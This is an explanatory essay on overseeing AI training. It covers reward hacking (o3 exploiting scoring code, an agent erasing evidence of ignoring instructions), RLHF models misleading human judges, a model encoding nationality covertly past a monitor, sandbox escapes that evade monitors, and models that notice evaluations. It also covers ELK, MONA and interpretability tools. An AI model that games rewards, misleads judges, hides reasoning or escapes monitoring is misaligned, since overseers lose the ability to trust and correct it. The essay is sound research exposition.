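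Suppose a model gives tax advice, and in 1% of its attempts it first thinks about old sailing ships. This makes its answers sound slightly grander, and the grader gives them 10 points, while equally good answers without the ships get 6. If rewards worked like fitness on the rose bush, each round of training would multiply the odds of thinking about ships by 10/6. The share of attempts that include ships would be 1.7% after one round and just over half after nine.

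An overseer who read the model's thoughts would find only thoughts about ships. The model has no plan to fool the grader, so knowing everything the model knows wouldn't reveal the flaw. The training system has a record that these answers score better, but the grader is its only measure of quality, so it has no record that the higher scores are undeserved. Nobody therefore knows about the flaw in this case, and calling it a flaw depends on what the engineers wanted from the grader.

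Alignment researchers disagree about how worrying this is. The more hopeful view is that training is much less clever than the models it will produce, so the most dangerous attacks should come from the models. Many of those attacks rely on something the model knows and the overseer doesn't, so an informed overseer would block them. The overseer also doesn't need to recognise every attack, because if it is unsure about a model, engineers can retrain the model until its workings are clearer.

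The critics answer that blocking one kind of attack leaves the others open, and that a strong argument for safety would have to cover every kind. Training also doesn't need to be clever if it can make enough attempts, just as a thief who tries every combination doesn't need to understand locks. Training can use far more computation than the model does, so it might eventually find flaws that the model never would.

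The hopeful reply is that training is also slow and continuous, so an overseer built from a slightly earlier version of the model could catch an attack while it was still developing. This is reasonable for gradient descent with small steps, but training methods may change. People sometimes improve things in leaps, so it must be possible to optimise that way, and a future training method might predict where a series of updates was heading and jump straight there. Another problem is that the overseer is as weak as the model at the start of training. The hope is that people with good tools can understand simple models at that stage without much help.

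When the process is slow, an overseer has time to notice it but may not know what to look for. Ships come up in the tax model's reasoning in 1% of its attempts and later in half of them, and no single mention looks worse than the earlier ones. The increase is suspicious because nothing about tax explains it. An overseer who noticed it would still have to work out that the grader was at fault.

It may also be hard to tell where an attack came from. A model that understood its own training might behave in ways that caused particular updates, and its attack would then seem to come from the training process.

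### Wrong answers that convince people

Human judges have weaknesses too, and many language models learn from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to get high scores from it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training makes models right more often or only more convincing.

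They used two tasks with known correct results. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, of which there were about 34 on average. But the rewards during training didn't depend on these correct results. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models.

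The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to build a reward model for the programs, so they watched people check programs. These people wrote only 2.4 tests on average, all of them simple, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in its set.

The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without saying which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. For the programs, 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

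| Task and training reward | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. With the first reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time after training. They were still trying, since those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training.

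The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on running tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all the tests its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to see because the code was tidier.

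Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the correct results. Those models became more accurate and misled people much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. The result for programs was partly predictable, because the researchers had modelled that reward on people's habit of writing simple tests, but this objection doesn't apply to the Chatbot Arena votes. The time limits are a bigger concern. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read the passages, so judges given more than three minutes might have done better, though the ordinary users whose votes help train chatbots often spend less time than that.

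The researchers call this misleading behaviour unintended, meaning that the developers didn't intend it, but it is less clear whether the models did. The researchers tried a probe similar to one that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On their own model, the probe was not much better than guessing. We would expect this result if the model had no intention to mislead and training had only made a persuasive style more common. But the probe might also have missed an intention that took a different form inside this model, so its failure is only weak evidence that the model had none.

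For the questions, information about the judges' habits entered the training through past judgments and votes. For the programs, it came from the researchers, who had watched people write tests. The training system then favoured outputs that suited those habits, whether or not anything in it represented a hurried reader.

### Models that recognise their own exploits

The models in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) seem to have understood much more about what they were doing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave them programming and research tasks. Some got high scores by exploiting the scoring code or finding answers they weren't supposed to see. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. In another set, where it could read all the scoring code, it did so in every run of one task.

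After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR tried telling o3 not to cheat on one task, but this made almost no difference. When METR presented the same task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 attempts.

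METR contrasts this with an older program that learned to play a boat-racing game. That program exploited the game's scoring too, but it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played. Ofria's organisms also lacked this kind of knowledge.

The ten answers came after the plan, so on their own they show only that o3 could recognise an exploit when asked about it. It may not have recognised the exploit earlier. But OpenAI also gave METR some of o3's private reasoning, chosen partly by an automatic classifier, and in the flagged cases o3 had reasoned explicitly about exploiting the task.

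o3 probably learned what users want from human writing and human ratings, and learned to exploit scoring code from training on tasks with automatic scores. METR's tests gave it no reward, so its behaviour there is evidence of what had paid off earlier.

A habit from training can also come with a mistaken assumption. On one programming task, models often tried to read the answers to contest questions, although the task didn't provide any. METR counted this as reward hacking because the models may have learned the behaviour by cheating in training. If so, they wrongly assumed that the task had a weakness, much as the frog mistakes a pellet for food.

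More recent accounts suggest the problem has continued. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a blog post from August, reports that such behaviour had become much worse and more sophisticated over the previous year, as developers scaled up this kind of training. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, one of Anthropic's agents exploited a loophole that its instructions ruled out. An OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use certain software and added code to erase the evidence of what it had done instead.

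Erasing evidence suggests that the agent expected someone to check, but concealment alone doesn't prove that a system understands it is being watched. Ofria's organisms hid their speed without expecting anything. o3's written reasoning is better evidence of understanding because it includes discussion of the exploit itself.

METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also teaches it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and repairing them, without punishing the model.

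### Rewarding one step at a time

Repairs only help with exploits that someone notices. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which limits what training can discover in order to prevent some exploits that nobody can detect.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that come later. If a task has T steps, it trains the action at step i to increase the total

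$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

(often with later rewards counting for less). MONA uses only

$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and r<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's approval, a judgment of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to make long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

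In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough tests and very easy ones both earn 0.9, and the program later earns 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are easy. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 1.4 and the easy ones with 1.9, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA leaves out the program's later reward and credits both with 0.9, so training doesn't favor the easy ones.

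The results followed this pattern. Ordinary training produced models that earned high rewards but wrote programs that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Both kinds of model tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one using only the rewritten version. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

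Ordinary training produced a model that avoided the penalties but still made more correct decisions than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities, then to reject those applications. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model did much worse. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to it.

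The model could develop this code because ordinary training adjusted how the model wrote the summary based on the result of the loan decision. MONA removes that connection, so training no longer rewards a summary for secretly helping the later decision. This works whether or not anything in the model or the training system understands the code.

It depends on keeping the later results out of the approval. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen model that read the summaries, the hidden use of nationality came back. Farquhar and colleagues also describe how an overseer could bring it back by asking a prediction market which summaries were most useful. Traders might notice the code and correctly expect those summaries to earn high rewards. The overseer would then approve of them without learning why they were useful.

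The researchers varied how many steps ahead training optimised an agent's reward in a simple grid world, where the agent pushed blocks into a hole. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking a camera, and agents optimised over more steps were more likely to do this. But when the overseer's forecasts were poor, agents had to be optimised over more steps to do the task well.

The main drawback of MONA is that it also prevents the model from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players, who recognised only afterwards that it was brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it.

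For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They thought the risks were limited then, though later incidents cast some doubt on that judgment. They also noted that MONA only removes a reward for exploits that take several steps, so a model could still carry one out for other reasons.

MONA also doesn't help with exploits that take a single step. A model that flatters a user, or persuades a hurried judge with an invented statistic, gets its reward immediately. MONA therefore wouldn't have prevented the results Wen and colleagues found, and it wouldn't stop the tax model from thinking about ships.

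## What an overseer has to inspect under each answer

Where an overseer has to look depends on where the information is, and that differs a good deal among the cases so far. An overseer will find only ships in the tax model's thoughts, but will sometimes find a plan to cheat in o3's.

| Case | Information | Who or what holds it | Does it survive in the product? | Can the product use or report it? |
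|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | how often a bad date means spam | the old mail, then the weight | yes, but not the number of messages behind it | uses it, can't report it |
| Averaging program | the temperature, and how sure to be | the estimate and the count | only the estimate | reports a number without the confidence |
| Cuckoo chick | why pushing out eggs pays | nobody, until biologists worked it out | only the habit | has the habit, can't report the reason |
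| CoinRun agent | that the reward was for the coin | the reward rule and the people who wrote it | often not | often runs past the coin |
| AlphaZero | which moves are good | the network and the search together | yes, if the search comes with the network | uses it; researchers extracted a little |
| KataGo | when an opponent can capture a ring | nothing in the training system, though the rules imply it | no | no |
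| Lookup table | that the design has a backdoor | the deceptive model, since deleted | the backdoor does, the reasoning doesn't | prints the design, can't report the backdoor |
| Tax model | that the grader overrates answers with ships | nobody | only the habit | has the habit, can't report the flaw |
| o3 | that its exploit isn't what the user wants | the model | yes | reports it when asked, on some tasks |

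An overseer can inspect the trained model alone. It can also examine the model's provenance, the record of how and why each part formed during training. Or it can watch the whole training system while it runs, which takes the most resources. If all the knowledge is in the model, inspecting the model should be enough.

### Asking the model

Christiano and colleagues imagine a security system called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. A model predicts the camera footage that a sequence of actions would produce, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted footage people like, even if the sequence is too complicated for people to follow. Christiano and colleagues think the model must know when a sequence tampers with the camera, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted the footage correctly.

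More cameras might help for a while, but people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the model through an added output, called the reporter, which shares the model's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply reliable answers only in simple situations, so they would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

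Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. Suppose the model represents what is at each point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A direct translator finds the diamond among the points and converts its position into people's terms. A human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened. If a plan lets the diamond be stolen but the footage still shows it in place, the translator reports that it's gone and the simulator reports that it's safe. Getting a model to report what it knows, as the translator does, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

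Rereading the training answers won't help here, because people wrote them based only on what they could see. If anything knows that the diamond is gone, it is the model.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a theorem about this problem. They represent the world as a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and they give the AI its own diagram, which may be wrong. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the value that the AI's diagram makes most probable given what the AI can observe. An AI with enough ability and information will guess right, so its honest answers will also be its truthful ones. Developers might therefore hope to get honest answers by rewarding truthful ones.

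The theorem rules out any guarantee that training will produce an AI that reports its own beliefs. It assumes that an evaluator rewards whichever answer it considers most likely, and makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. It also assumes that the training method does not favor one AI over another when both do as well as possible in every training condition. Such a method may produce an AI that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead.

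Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A model that judges the code and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict will both score 1,000. They will disagree only later, on a bug too subtle for the engineer to see. If the engineer instead mislabels ten pieces in a way the model can learn, for example by always missing one type of error, the model that predicts the verdict still scores 1,000, while the model that honestly judges the code scores 990. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this situation every AI that does as well as possible will be dishonest.

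The result with a perfect evaluator follows almost directly from the fact that equal scores give training no basis for selecting one function over another, which was also the problem in CoinRun. The result is useful because it shows which assumptions someone would have to break to avoid its conclusion. Indifference seems the easiest to challenge, because real training favours simple functions. If translating is simpler than simulating a person, training might produce the translator every time. But nobody has shown that it is simpler, and the theorem gives no probability for either outcome.

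Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This assumption excludes the mismatch between points in space and "in the vault", which Christiano and colleagues consider a central part of the problem. Without the assumption, it may be hard even to define an honest answer, because the question might refer to something that doesn't exist in the AI's picture of the world.

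### How far anyone can see inside

The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, so an overseer who can also see how a model reaches its answers has more evidence to use. The easiest way to get this evidence is to read what the model writes while it reasons, but that writing is becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

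The institute measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take the same student about six minutes.

In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in a much smaller share of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that involved the most complicated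 actions. Tests like this may be losing value, since AISI found that a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test.

How developers train a model partly determines how readable its reasoning is. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to some changes in architecture and to base models that predict text more accurately. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Anyone who wants readable reasoning therefore has to plan for it before the model is trained.

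The other way is to inspect the activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. Researchers once hoped to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved away from that aim towards problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another is that investigations into misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

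One tool that might answer such questions turns activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model being studied. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt activations match the originals. When the researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported this finding.

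This design avoids one problem with the SmartVault's reporter. People don't grade the descriptions, so the copy that writes them gains nothing from predicting what people would believe. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions either, so the two copies could start to give ordinary words private meanings, much as the loan model learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of a summary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is encouraging. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

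An overseer with these tools has a fair chance of detecting a plan like o3's in the finished model. This requires access to the activations but not the developer's records, so an outside evaluator could do it. But even with perfect tools, the overseer would find no deceptive reasoning in the lookup table and no explanation of the ships in the tax model.

### Searching back through saved copies

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes that engineers save copies of the model during training and build the overseer from an old copy that they already trust. They give the overseer extra time, tools and help from people so that it can judge newer models. They run each inspection before a new model has trained for enough steps that it could fool the overseer. If the overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, it searches back for the point where the behaviour began, and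 the engineers retrain the model from just before that point in a way that fixes the problem.

Suppose the engineers have saved 1,024 copies since the last inspection, and the newest one behaves unacceptably. The overseer checks the middle copy. If that one is fine, the trouble came later, so the overseer next checks the middle of the later half. Otherwise, the overseer checks the middle of the earlier half. By continuing to halve the range this way, the overseer can find a good copy with a bad one right after it in only ten checks.

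This works best if the behaviour stays once it has appeared. If it appeared at copy 200, disappeared at 400 and returned at 900, the overseer would find copies 512, 768 and 896 acceptable and trace the behaviour to copy 900. The engineers would then miss the first appearance, which might have been easier to explain.

The proposal also depends on models changing gradually. N is the number of steps before a model can fool the overseer, so the scheme can still work if a model becomes unacceptable much sooner. But if one update could turn an honest model into one that fools its overseer, no trusted copy would be recent enough to judge it. AlphaZero's chess concepts developed quickly after about step 32,000, but still over thousands of steps, and an overseer with copies from that period could have followed them. It is harder to say whether deception would develop as slowly, because a model might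 acquire all the necessary abilities for other reasons and then need only a small change to its aims.

Some supporters of inspecting the history think it is too late to check for deception once a model is finished, because a deceptive model will work against the overseer's tools. They would look for an earlier sign, such as the model developing goals beyond its present task, and correct it before it has any reason to deceive. Others reply that a detector trained on many deceptive models could become good at spotting them, at least if the models aren't much cleverer than their overseer. That reply seems fair for models that are still deceiving someone, but it doesn't help with the lookup table, where the deceiver is no longer present.

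Training history could also help when a model has an internal test of what the overseer will accept. The model might use such a test to choose acceptable actions, or to tell when it could get away with bad ones. The two uses may look alike in the finished network. Hubinger suggests that an overseer who could see how the test developed could better judge whether its purpose was deception.

Keeping this record is expensive but possible. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a thousand copies take up two petabytes. To resume training exactly from an old copy, engineers also need the optimizer state from that moment, including any momentum totals. The inspections probably account for most of the cost, since each one has to be good enough to trust.

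### From a behaviour back to its data

Finding the step at which a behaviour appeared doesn't explain why it appeared. For that, engineers can try to trace it to particular training examples. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, described a simple way to do this. If z is a training example and z′ is a case we want to explain, the influence of z is roughly

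$$\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(z';\theta_t)$$

where ℓ is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the parameters, and the sum covers the steps t at which training used z. Each term estimates how much the update for z lowered the loss on z′. In practice the method uses a selection of saved copies instead of every step.

We can try this on the first step of the spam filter's training, when both parameters are zero. For a spam message with a bad date, the gradient is −0.5 for the weight and −0.5 for the bias. If z′ is another such message, the dot product is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and a step size of 0.1 gives an influence of 0.05. This is close to the actual drop in the loss on z′, which is 0.049 (from 0.693 to 0.644). An honest message with a bad date would have an influence of −0.05 on z′. The final weight does not contain any of these gradients or influences.

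Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a related method on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method estimates how the trained model would differ if one training example had been given slightly more weight. They used it to find the training text that most influenced an answer in which a model said it did not want to be shut down. For a small model, the passages they found mostly shared phrases with the answer, while for the largest model they were related in theme. A search for matching words would have missed the largest model's passages, which were about survival and AIs with humanlike feelings.

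Such methods give estimates. The surest way to test an estimate is to retrain the model without the suspected data, which is usually too expensive for a large model. A tendency may also come from thousands of examples that each contribute very little. But an overseer does not always need the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their activation descriptions to automated investigators, which could sometimes work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data.

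### Training the overseer alongside the model

An overseer that reads the record afterwards has to reconstruct what the model learned. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano instead proposes training the overseer jointly with the model. In the debate version, a human judges, and the debaters can cite individual training examples and use the model's weights and activations. As the model learns something useful, the debaters can draw on the same internal work, so they don't have to discover everything separately.

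Access to the internal work may still not be enough. Christiano imagines a program that predicts events in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom. Someone might reasonably say the program has many beliefs about Alice and Bob, but it represents only atoms. To match those beliefs, the overseer has to find a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people. It can test a proposed rule by checking whether the rule explains things already known about the room. The SmartVault's direct translator needs a similar rule to get from points in space to "in the vault".

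Christiano splits the problem into whether a debate would be good enough if the debaters argued perfectly, and whether sharing weights and inspecting activations would bring real debaters close enough to that. He thinks that without further mechanisms, none of his practical versions would plausibly satisfy ascription universality, his condition for trusting an overseer over the model. So joint training is currently a research direction rather than a method a company could adopt.

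Joint training, if it worked, would cover more than a set of saved copies does. The overseer could take account of how many candidates a search had tried, which was the deciding factor for the program that detected bluffing. If the overseer were about as large as the model, joint training would require roughly twice as much computing, or more. Only the developer could run it, so outsiders would have to trust the developer's account.

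### Numbers that carry a taste for owls

Even an overseer with the full training data can fail to see what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of these, then asked for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

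Misalignment passed between models in the same way. A model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code generated lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the rest sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. But traits generally didn't pass between models that started from different base models, and a model didn't pick up the trait just from reading the numbers in its prompt.

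The importance of a shared starting point suggests an explanation. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same parameters, and training then moves the teacher's by a small amount Δ. If J is the slope of the outputs with respect to the parameters, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. One gradient step towards those outputs moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, and

$$\Delta \cdot J^{\top} J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

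So a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small step. Real training takes many steps, so the result only partly explains the experiments.

A model with two parameters illustrates this. Raising either parameter by 1 raises the model's liking for owls by 1. Its numerical output rises by 2 when the first parameter rises by 1, and by 1 when the second does. Training the teacher to like owls raises both its parameters by 0.1, so its numerical output rises by 0.3. The student trains only on this output. With a step size of 0.1, its parameters rise by 0.06 and 0.03, so its liking for owls rises by 0.09. In a different model, where raising the first parameter by 1 lowers the liking for owls by 1, the same step would lower that liking by 0.03.

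Training on the lists of numbers gives a preference for owls to a student model with the right starting weights, but not to most others. An overseer would find no sign of that preference in the starting weights or in the lists, even after reading every one. Recording that another model wrote the data, and that it shared the student's starting weights, takes almost no effort and would at least let the overseer know which model to examine.

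An overseer could find the finished student's liking for owls by asking it about animals. A harmful tendency that appears only in rare situations would be much harder to find that way.

### What a model can report about its training

Models can sometimes describe tendencies that their training data never described. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions in which the preferred answer was always the riskier one, though the examples never mentioned a taste for risk. When the researchers asked the model about itself, it called itself bold and inclined to take risks, while a model trained on the safer answers called itself cautious. Models trained to write insecure code also tended to report that their code was less secure. The questions included no training examples, so the information must have come from the parameters.

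Reports about hidden triggers were less consistent. Some models showed signs of recognising that their behaviour depended on an unusual feature of the input, even when that feature was absent. But when asked to name the trigger, the models usually couldn't.

Unlike the spam filter, such models can report something about what they learned, but they may not be able to report how they learned it. A model that describes itself as risk-seeking may have no access to the training examples that made it so. Its answer is also a product of training, so it may describe itself in whatever way people have rewarded, which is the same problem as with the human simulator. Betley and colleagues' models had no obvious incentive to hide that they were risk-seeking, unlike a model that predicts its overseer will retrain it. Self-reports are most useful as leads that an overseer can check against behaviour, activations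 or data.

### Whether any of this needs the word "knows"

Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, and say they use the word in its common-sense way. Their proofs don't depend on a definition of knowledge, because they use the AI's own diagram of the world and the probabilities that follow from it, whether or not these are true or justified. But the proofs need something like belief inside the model. If the SmartVault's model had no internal state that represented where the diamond was, there would be no difference between an honest reporter and a dishonest one.

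Work on provenance needs even less. An engineer who finds the copy where a behaviour first appeared, or the messages that raised a weight, has learned what caused the change. Similarly, the shared starting point and the lists of numbers together caused the preference for owls, and saying that the training process knew about owls adds nothing to that explanation.

The word "know" can still do harm because it affects what people look for. Someone who hears that the training "knew" the grader overrated ships may look for that fact in the logs, which contain only scores. Someone who concludes that only models know things may delete the old copies of the model and the data once training ends. That would be a worse mistake, because an investigator can work out causes from those files even if no person or part of the training system ever knew them.
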